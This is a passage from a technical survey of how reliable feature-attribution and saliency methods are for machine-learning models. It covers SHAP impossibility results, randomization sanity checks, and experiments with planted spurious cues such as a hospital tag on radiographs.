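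For each task, the rule compared the score or its absolute value with a threshold. Trying 40 thresholds gave a curve of true positives against false positives, where guessing would give a diagonal line. The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to the diagonal in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. Setting the size of the range anywhere from 1% to 50%, instead of 10%, made little difference.

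The results on tables are more informative than those on images. Simpler methods sometimes succeeded on tables, so the tasks were solvable, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients still failed. On images even the gradient failed, so the difficulty may lie partly in the task, which was to predict the effect of slightly changing one pixel. The experiments did not test groups of pixels that change together, such as those in a hospital tag.

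The researchers also computed Integrated Gradients with only 20 steps, the low end of the range its inventors recommend. On images, they had to approximate SHAP by blocking out groups of pixels. More exact scores might have done slightly better, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a large improvement.

### Running the model instead

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model on changed inputs, which is a counterfactual input test repeated at random values. To test whether the output rises by at least ε when a feature changes by up to δ, the engineer runs the model on n values of the feature picked at random from that range. She concludes that the model responds if any of the outputs rises by at least ε.

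She needs to know the model's steepness limit L, which means that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. A rise of ε then cannot be an isolated spike. It must have a region of raised outputs around it, which takes up a share 2ε/(Lδ) of the tested range. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a feature change of up to 5% and an output rise of 1%, the share is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of 92%.

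The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels, the raised region fills 0.4¹⁰ of the tested range, or about one part in 10,000, and a sensitivity of 90% takes about 20,000 runs. This assumes the region lies wholly inside the range. If the output peaks where all ten pixels have changed as much as possible, only half of the region's width falls inside the range for each pixel, and the same sensitivity takes about 22 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, without further knowledge of the model, no test can do much better in the worst case.

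These numbers are large because the test has to cover every combination of pixel values. Painting out a tag is one combination, which the engineer can specify in advance and test with one extra run for each radiograph. She can skip the search because she knows which change matters. If she doesn't know, she has to do the full search, and the attribution scores give her no general way to avoid it.

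### Averaging scores over many inputs

For f(x) = x, the score is zero only at x = 0, and its average absolute value over the whole baseline is 0.5. An engineer could therefore average the absolute scores over many inputs and dismiss a feature only if the average is close to zero. Scientists in many fields already rank features by this average. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives examples from medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

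They show that the repair fails. In their main example, two features lie on a ring, so only certain combinations of values occur. The interventional SHAP score of one feature is zero at every point on the ring, yet the output clearly depends on that feature. They found this function by computer, using a standard optimisation method. SHAP scores are linear in the function's outputs, so the method can require that feature's scores to be zero on the ring while maximising the difference in output between two points that differ only in that feature.

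The table below illustrates this with invented outputs for nine combinations. Only the four in bold occur in the data, all equally often.

| | Feature 2 = 1 | Feature 2 = 2 | Feature 2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 1 | −3 | **1** | −3 |
| Feature 1 = 2 | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| Feature 1 = 3 | 3 | **−1** | 3 |

Take the input (1, 2). With no features known, the average output over the data is 0. If feature 1 is added first, the software holds it at 1 and draws feature 2 from the data, where it is 2 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 3 a quarter of the time. The average output falls to −1, so feature 1 contributes −1. If feature 2 is added first, the average output stays at 0, and adding feature 1 raises it to 1, a contribution of +1. The two contributions cancel, so feature 1's score is 0. They also cancel at the other three real inputs.

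Yet changing feature 1 from 1 to 3 while feature 2 stays at 2 moves the output from 1 to −1, and both inputs occur in the data. A counterfactual input test would detect this change. The score does not reflect it because the outputs of −3 and 3, on feature combinations that never occur, exactly offset the real effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove when it is safe to discard a feature. They define the extended support as all combinations of the features' individual values, which in the example means all nine cells. The function ignores a feature on the extended support if and only if the feature's interventional SHAP score is zero at every point there. Feature 1 scores −2 or 2 at the four corners, so the function depends on it.

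An engineer can shuffle each column of a data table separately, run Kernel SHAP on the shuffled table and average the absolute scores for each feature. If a feature's average is small, some function that ignores the feature closely approximates the model. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, if the average is at most ε, the mean squared difference between the function and the model is below d²ε, plus an allowance for Kernel SHAP's sampling error.

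This guarantee is weak for models with many features, because the bound d²ε grows with the square of the number of features. With ten features and an average score of 0.001, the bound is 0.1, which allows typical differences of about 0.3 in a probability. A constant output of 0.5 is always within a mean squared difference of 0.25 from the model's probability, so the bound is useful only if it is below 0.25. For an image of 10,000 pixels, that requires an average score below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The condition can also be stricter than an engineer needs, because a feature fails it even if the model responds to that feature only on combinations of inputs that will never occur.

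The ring was constructed deliberately and does not show that ordinary training produces such functions. It matters more when a supplier has a reason to hide a dependence, because the optimisation shows that SHAP values for a feature the model uses can be zero for every patient in the data, even when computed exactly and honestly.

### Recourse and robustness

A related limit concerns recourse, which is a change a person can make to get a better decision, such as paying off a debt before applying for a loan. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever a change within reach would help the person enough, its scores point in the direction of such a change. They call it robust if a small change in the input never makes the scores jump. They prove that for any reasonable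 measure of benefit, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

The model f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose a person can change x by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. They have to increase x if it is positive and decrease it if it is negative. At x = 0 either direction works, so the score there can be positive or negative, but not zero. A score that changes smoothly from negative to positive must be zero at x = 0, so it fails there.

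Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a website that accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. When the two are almost equally bright, good advice has to change abruptly between nearly identical photographs, because one applicant should lighten the background and another should darken it.

This theorem is broader than the one by Bilodeau and colleagues because it covers every attribution method and also counterfactual explanations, but narrower because the conflict arises only around certain inputs. The conflict disappears for some classes of model, such as linear ones, and a method could avoid it by returning several sets of scores, one for each way to improve. An engineer who checks the quality of a map by whether it stays the same under tiny changes to the image may see a sudden jump that reflects the model correctly.

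### Replies in defence of attribution

Defenders can fairly object that specificity and sensitivity in the theorem are worst-case quantities, so a rule that works for 99.9% of models and fails for a few gets the same rating as a coin flip. The experiments partly address this objection by showing near-chance performance on ordinary trained networks, at least for small changes to single features. They don't establish how well scores predict the effect of larger changes or of changes to a group of pixels.

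A second objection is that the theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores, whereas real users know more. Knowing the prediction is not enough, because models A and B above also have the same output at x = 0. Knowing the difference between the feature's value and its average can help a great deal if the model is simple. In a linear model, dividing the SHAP score by that difference gives the weight exactly. The experiments did not test this use of the scores, because they applied the same threshold to the raw scores whether a feature was above or below its average. With that rule, even a linear model would often have appeared to respond in the wrong direction. The rule may therefore explain some of the poor performance on the question of direction, although many people do read SHAP scores this way.

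Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, consider a user who knows a model's prediction and the class of functions the model belongs to. They call an explanation informative if the set of functions in the class that fits both the prediction and the explanation is less flexible than the set that fits the prediction. They measure a set's flexibility by how well its functions can fit random labels on a sample of points.

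By this standard, SHAP scores are uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth. The scores at an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can keep those values fixed and still fit any labels at other points. SHAP scores become informative for trees of limited depth, although the proof uses at least 2ᴷ sample points for depth K, which is over a million for depth 20. Gradients are also uninformative if the model may be any differentiable function, but they become informative if they are bounded and change gradually.

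This result supports the defenders on one point, since prior knowledge about the model can make a useless score useful. But people rarely have the required kind of knowledge about a large network. The standard is also coarse, because an explanation can count as uninformative even if it rules out many particular functions, and as informative even if it reduces the flexibility of the set of remaining functions by only a tiny amount.

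Many defenders of SHAP would say that it was meant to divide credit among features, not to predict how a model responds when they change. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes the scores as shares of the difference between the prediction with all feature values known and the prediction with none known. Sarpong and Commey call confusing attribution with the effect of an intervention a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high. No experiment can refute the defenders' reply, because it is about what the scores mean. The experiments only confirm that a feature's share of the credit is a poor guide to how the prediction changes when that feature is changed.

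Accepting this reply means accepting the main objection to using the scores in an assurance case, because "The output does not depend on the tag" is a claim about how the output responds when the tag changes. People also use the scores to support such claims. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That conclusion may have been right, but the scores alone could not establish it.

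As the previous section showed, the credit given to the tag matches the model's response to painting the tag out of the radiograph when the only baseline is that edited image. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns changes that stop short of the baseline. Painting out the tag changes the radiograph all the way to the baseline.

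## Whether attribution maps depend on the model

Some attribution maps hardly depend on the model, which is a more basic fault than being a poor guide to how the model responds to changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one example, they used a network trained to estimate bone age to draw a Guided Backpropagation map of a hand radiograph from the bone-age competition. They then replaced every weight in the network with a random number and drew the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, although the second network could not estimate bone age.

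### Randomizing weights and labels

The weight test starts with a trained network and its attribution map for an image. The researchers replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, compute the map again and compare it with the original. They then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. In a variant, they randomize one layer at a time and keep the trained weights in the others. If the map depends on what the network has learned, it should change.

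In the label test, researchers shuffle the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 8, and train a new network until it predicts the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. The network can do this only by memorising the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. Its attribution maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. If a map stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

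They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet, and randomized its layers in 17 blocks. They also used two kinds of small network, one convolutional and one not, trained on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label test used only the small networks. To compare two maps, they used three kinds of measure:

- **Spearman rank correlation** ranks the pixels by score in each map and correlates the ranks. The researchers computed it both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values.
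- **SSIM** (structural similarity) compares the maps patch by patch for average level, contrast and pattern. Identical maps score 1.
- **HOG correlation** summarises the direction of the edges in each small cell of a map and correlates the summaries.

To calibrate the similarity measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All the measures were within 0.002 of zero, so a high similarity between two maps is unlikely to be due to chance.

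Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. In the weight test, Guided Backpropagation maps did not change on any network or data set, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation maps looked different but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The shape of a bird was still visible in the map after researchers randomized several blocks of Inception v3, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

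Grad-CAM's good result also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed among the highest, close to those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed.

### The comparison with an edge detector

A classical edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance, especially to maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird", so a viewer who expects the network to use the bird will take the outline as confirmation.

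The hospital tag's printed letters have sharp edges, so an edge detector would mark the tag on every radiograph, whether or not the model used it.

The resemblance comes partly from the design of convolutional networks. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a very simple one, which slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that touch it, counting only the positions where the ReLU is active. In an evenly lit area, neighbouring ReLUs are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Along an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient varies and the edge shows up in the map even if the network is untrained.

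### Why some maps ignore the last layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same failure in a wider group of methods, which send scores back through the network under special rules instead of the gradient. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides each unit's score among the inputs that fed it. Several versions send back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, multiplying by many such matrices makes the final pattern of scores nearly independent of the starting scores.

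Maps for different classes can become nearly identical within a few layers. Suppose every layer has the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and one map starts from the class "cat" with scores (1, 0) and another from "dog" with scores (0, 1). After one layer the scores are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), and a viewer could not tell the maps apart. An ordinary gradient uses matrices that contain negative numbers, which allow the differences to survive.

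Sixt and colleagues tested eight such methods on 200 images per network and found that all except DeepLIFT produced maps that were nearly independent of the later layers. On one image, a version of LRP produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". This is stronger evidence than the randomization tests alone, because both maps came from the same trained network with its weights unchanged. The last layer determines which class the network predicts, so a map that doesn't depend on that layer cannot explain why the network predicted one class over another.

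### The argument and its premises

The case against a method that fails the weight test has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A map that explains a model must vary with the model.
2. This map does not vary when researchers randomize the model.
3. So this map does not explain the model.

The critics accept the idea behind premise 1, but they argue that researchers sometimes tested premise 2 badly and that the correct maps for some pairs of models are alike. They also object to ranking methods by the size of the change.

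### Whether the map really stays the same

An earlier workshop paper by the main study's group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in a note that the similarity for their method came from two choices in the analysis.

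One choice was to include black pixels. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. If 80% of the pixels score zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, the rank correlation of the absolute scores is still about 0.98. The other choice was to discard the signs. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digit images:

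| Scores compared | Rank correlation after randomizing the network |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | about 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | about 0 |

The remaining 0.4 comes from the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula, which is the pixel's brightness when the baseline is black. If a bright pixel of 200 and a dim one of 5 each get a random gradient between −1 and 1, the bright pixel will have the larger absolute score about 99% of the time, though its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. Any map that includes this factor therefore keeps the shape of the image.

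The main study also reported signed correlations, so the two sides agree on the numbers. The remaining question is how people use the map. An engineer who reads the signed scores gets information that depends on the network, but a heat map of absolute values shows the outline of the hand for almost any network.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the brightness factor. On Inception v3, this roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps, and the maps looked random from the third step of randomization. On a BERT language model they had trained to classify sentences by sentiment, Integrated Gradients was sensitive to the weights with or without the factor. The software adds up the scores of the many numbers that represent each word, so positive and negative scores largely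 cancel. The team checked these patterns on only ten examples of each kind. They advise users to compare maps with and without the factor, although without it the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

Similarity measures can also make a useless map look good. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, analyse SSIM, which contains the term

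(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero and the term is close to zero. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get the lowest similarity and the best score in the weight test. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues, in which noise scored almost exactly zero, points the same way. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so a low similarity may show that a map is noisy as well as that it depends on the model.

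Cosine similarity can make a smooth attribution map seem unaffected by the model's weights. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, with its own built-in attribution map. After all the weights were randomized, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The same map could therefore pass or fail the test depending on the measure chosen. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two maps whose scores are positive and vary little. For example, two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

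### Whether the correct map should change

The correct attribution map for a random network may be the same as for a trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for the trained network marks the digit. If a random network already forms a reasonable representation of its input, a correct map for that network may mark the digit too. We could then conclude nothing about the method from the agreement between the maps. ImageNet photographs may have the same effect, because they often show one centred object that matches the label.

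In causal terms, the task is a confounder. It determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers test, so a lack of difference between maps may reflect the task and not the method. The remedy is to use tasks for which the two networks should have different maps, and Yona and Greenfeld constructed several:

| Images | What the network must name | What a correct map should mark |
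|---|---|---|
| A digit with a rectangle, a ring or nothing added | the added shape, if any | the shape |
| The same images | the digit | the digit |
| Two small photographs in random positions, one from each of two groups of classes | the object from the first group | the photograph of that object |

Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, because their maps marked the object that decided the label and differed from the maps of a random network. On the pairs of photographs, the random network's map covered both pictures, while the trained network's map covered only the relevant one. In a further test, the network had to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half deleted, which made up about half of the set. The Guided Backpropagation maps again differed from those of a random network.

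These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is always independent of the model. The researchers compared example maps by eye, but unlike in most such comparisons, they knew the right answer. The results are also compatible with the finding that Guided Backpropagation ignores the last layers, because training on a two-object task can change the lower layers too, and a map that responds only to those layers would still pass the test.

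Binder and colleagues give three reasons why a map should keep some of its structure when researchers randomize from the top:

- The lower layers have not changed yet. If they do not respond to a patch of plain grass, nothing above them can, and a correct map stays blank there.
- Strong activations usually keep their influence. Suppose a randomized unit receives ten strong activations and ten weak ones, and each strong one is at least ten times as large as any weak one. If the strong ones raise the unit's output, the chance that the weak ones raise it as much is at most about 3%.
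- Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores, so a correct map should also have stayed similar.

A map that changed completely in such a case would be wrong. The argument is weaker once every layer is random, because no trained lower layers or activations remain. The bone-age map persisted even after complete randomization. Defending it against that result requires Yona and Greenfeld's argument that a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to the hand.

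### Rankings by randomization and by occlusion

An attribution is faithful if it agrees with how the model's output changes when the features change. Binder and colleagues measured this by occlusion on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. For each image, they replaced the 30 regions with the highest average scores, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded how quickly the output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The weight test reversed this order, and Guided Backpropagation did badly. Five of the paper's six authors helped invent LRP, but they had no such stake in Guided Backpropagation.

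The disagreement is less surprising if the two tests measure different things. In a photograph with one main object, covering the object will lower the output for most classes the network might have named. A map that marks the object can therefore do well in the occlusion test even if it doesn't depend on the layers that decide between classes. Blurring also removes edges and fine texture, which Guided Backpropagation maps tend to mark. Scoring an edge detector in the same test would show how much of the success comes from the photograph rather than the network.

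Binder and colleagues accept that occlusion is imperfect because it creates unnatural images, but it tests the trained model that people will use, while the weight test relies on maps from randomized models that nobody would use. They conclude that researchers should use the weight test only to check whether randomization affects a map at all, and should not use its similarity scores to rank the methods that pass.

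### Repairs to the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the checks' known faults one by one, beginning with the order in which layers are randomized. Starting with the layer nearest the input destroys the features that all later layers depend on. Randomizing a single layer at either end reduced the networks' accuracy on ImageNet to chance, but the maps changed much more when randomization started from the input. Even Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by randomization, became more sensitive to it. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

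Their smooth version of the test reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomized networks. With this change, gradient-based methods looked less sensitive to the model, while the result for Guided Backpropagation barely changed. However, the gap between the most and least sensitive methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. On this evidence, noise accounts for about a tenth of the difference between methods.

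Their efficient version avoids comparing two maps. It sorts the scores of a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is low when most scores fall in a few bins and high when they are spread out. The result is the relative rise in entropy after complete randomization:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the result is 0.5. The reasoning is that a network without knowledge should produce a less orderly map. This version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the original finding.

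The efficient version, however, does not measure where the scores are. If randomization moved all the high scores from the bones to the tag without changing their values, the entropy would not change and the result would be zero. An edge detector also gets zero. A result of zero therefore cannot distinguish a method that does not use the model from one whose map moves when the model changes.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests from 0 to 1, by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The original test did not score highest in any of the 16 comparisons. It scored between 0.52 and 0.69, while the better of the two new versions scored between 0.55 and 0.74, though several of the differences were within the variation between runs. In some settings, established methods such as Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked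 slightly below random noise.

The maps from all ten attribution methods changed to some degree when the researchers randomized the network's weights, so all ten methods pass the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend. That test can reject an edge detector, but it does not help in choosing between the usual methods.

### Use on other models since 2023

The test has nevertheless become routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the metrics for whether an explanation reflects the model. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of satellite and aerial image classifiers, uses the efficient version.

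Verdicts often belong to a method and a network together. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and their SmoothGrad versions on three networks that find objects in photographs. They judged 15 detections by eye on six criteria, with higher totals for greater sensitivity to the weights:

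| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLU units, so the method's special rule never applies and it reduces to the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, it produced a checkerboard pattern with or without trained weights, and the pattern raised the SSIM even when the highlights had moved. Padmanabhan and colleagues say in one place that all the methods pass the weight test and in another that only the explanations from EfficientDet-D0 pass, which shows how much the verdict depends on an unstated threshold.

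The evidence from transformers is also inconclusive. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomizing a small transformer's weights from the top layer down destroyed its attention maps. But the evidence is a set of pictures from one network, and noisy maps would look destroyed too.

Papers treat failures of the randomization test differently. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a method related to LRP whose maps hardly changed when the researchers randomized the last three layers of an image network, with a HOG correlation of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper reports this result but, citing Binder and colleagues, treats the test as one diagnostic among several. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the test but, for similar reasons, drops SSIM and relies on rank correlation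 and HOG.

Some versions of the test are too easy to pass. *LAYER* (2025) scores the layers of tissue in medical images of people with low back pain. The researchers checked the scores by randomizing the model and showing that the average size of the scores fell significantly. But scores can shrink because a random network's output varies less, while the ranking of the tissue layers stays the same. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adds a test in which the researchers shuffle an image's pixels and expect the map to change. An edge detector would pass that test without using the model, because its output depends on the image.

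### What a pass and a fail show

A program could seed a random number generator with a model's weights and draw the resulting noise over a radiograph. The map would be identical every time for the same model, and changing a single weight would change the whole map. This program would pass the weight test and the label test with the lowest possible similarity scores, yet its maps would have nothing to do with the features the model uses. Passing these tests therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

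The tests also compare a competent network with one that cannot do the task, whereas the engineer wants to tell a bone-age model that relies on the tag from an equally accurate one that uses the bones. Her two models differ much less, and may share most of what their lower layers have learned. A method could pass the tests and still draw nearly the same map for both.

A failed randomization test is not evidence against a method until researchers have ruled out other reasons for the similarity between maps. They need to check that randomization changed the model's output, since randomizing one layer of ResNet-34 changed it only partly. They also need to check that the similarity measure gives a low value for maps known to be unrelated, with signs kept and pixels that score zero by construction left out. Finally, they need a task for which the correct maps differ. Guided Backpropagation passes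 on the tasks that Yona and Greenfeld built for this purpose, so the claim that it does not depend on the model is too strong. The narrower claim that it and most versions of LRP do not depend on the last layers is better supported, partly by a proof about positive matrices and by maps for two classes from one trained network.

If an engineer gets the same attribution map from her bone-age model and from a copy with random weights, the map is no evidence of what her model learned, even if it is correct for both. She doesn't need to know what caused the failure to decide whether to use the map. Running this weight test on her own model and radiographs takes little work, and it can rule out a map before anyone relies on it.

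## Whether attributions reveal planted spurious features

To test whether an explanation can distinguish a model that relies on the hospital tag from one that uses the bones, researchers need examples of both. Trained models don't come with a record of the features they use, so researchers build their own pairs. They add a shortcut to the training images, confirm that the resulting model relies on it, and then check whether an explanation reveals that reliance.

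### Planting a shortcut and confirming that the model uses it

Adebayo and colleagues used the hand radiographs, divided into five age classes; knee radiographs, divided into five grades of arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set of images, they linked one class to a cue unrelated to the task: the "MGH" tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. Each cue occupies a known part of the image, so the researchers knew what a correct map should mark.

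A model trained on tagged images may still ignore the tag, so the researchers measured reliance with a *spurious score*. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the linked class, added the cue, and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class. For example, if a bone-age model places 150 untagged radiographs in the older classes and adding the tag moves 132 of them to "before puberty", the score is 132/150 = 0.88. If the tag moves only 9, the score is 0.06. The researchers called a model flawed if its score for one of the cues was above 0.85, and sound if its scores were below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

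The spurious score is a counterfactual input test that only adds the feature. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar test with small photographs of dogs, ships and cars. The researchers pasted a coloured square into the corner of some training photographs of dogs, and later into test photographs of ships. As the share of training dogs with the square rose, accuracy fell both on ships with the square and on dogs without it. Reliance on the square therefore varied in degree, which is a good reason to measure it in each model rather than infer it from the training data.

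### Maps of a tag and of a blur

Adebayo and colleagues drew maps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They compared maps using SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity measure from the randomization checks, and read 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They had three main measures:

- **Known signal:** the similarity between a flawed model's map of an image with the cue and an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
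- **Unknown signal:** the similarity between a flawed model's maps and a sound model's maps of images without the cue. A high value is bad, because someone who looks only at such images would notice nothing odd.
- **False alarm:** the similarity between the two models' maps of images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the map looks much the same whether or not the model relies on the cue.

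The results for the hand radiographs were:

| Measure | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Unknown signal | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
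| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, and results for the stripes were similar. None marked the blur well, even though the flawed models relied on it just as heavily. A blur has no outline for a heat map to show because it consists of small differences between neighbouring pixels all over the background.

The maps also marked the tag when the model did not rely on it. On the hand radiographs, the similarity between the sound models' maps of tagged images and the ideal tag-only map ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the sound models' gradient maps matched the tag-only map slightly better (0.76) than the flawed models' did (0.71). Anyone who took a bright tag as proof of reliance would have suspected the sound model at least as much as the flawed one.

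These similarity values are hard to interpret, however, because an ideal map of a small tag is almost blank, and two mostly blank maps may get a high SSIM score. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested the known-signal measure on artificial heat maps in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. Perfect maps scored 1.000 and maps of pure noise scored 0.965.

The unknown-signal results are weaker evidence against attribution than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. On their scale, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the maps of flawed and sound models were only weakly similar, so the maps differed even on untagged radiographs. But two sound models trained from different random starting points would also give somewhat different maps, and the tables don't include this comparison. An engineer also normally has only one model, with no sound version to compare it with.

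The researchers also tested two kinds of explanation that do not score pixels. In the first, concept activation, the user supplies example images of a concept, such as a tag. The method finds the direction in the model's internal activations that separates these images from others, then measures whether moving in that direction raises the model's output for a class. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between flawed and sound models.

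Methods that rank training images by their influence on a prediction exposed the planted cue only if the user chose a test image that contained it. A variant of concept activation finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

### A study of 200 people

Measures of similarity cannot show whether a person would notice the problem. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw an explanation. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious cues and did not tell the other group. The table gives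 the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Sound model, blinded | Sound model, told | Flawed model, blinded | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only one group rejected a flawed model, and its participants had been told about the cues and saw concept scores. Participants who were told about the cues but saw SmoothGrad maps gave the flawed model a 3, the middle of the scale.

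Explanations did lower blinded participants' median rating of the flawed model, from 4 with predictions alone to 3 with any kind of explanation, and the researchers report these drops as statistically significant. Blinded participants who saw SmoothGrad maps also rated the sound model higher than the flawed one. But a one-point difference between medians is hard to trust, because informed participants who saw only predictions rated the flawed model 4 and the sound one 3.

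The study is good evidence that a heat map does not reliably alert an ordinary user to spurious features. It is weaker evidence about specialists, since a radiologist who spends weeks with one bone-age model knows the images far better than a survey participant knows a set of dog photographs.

### Differences that people cannot see

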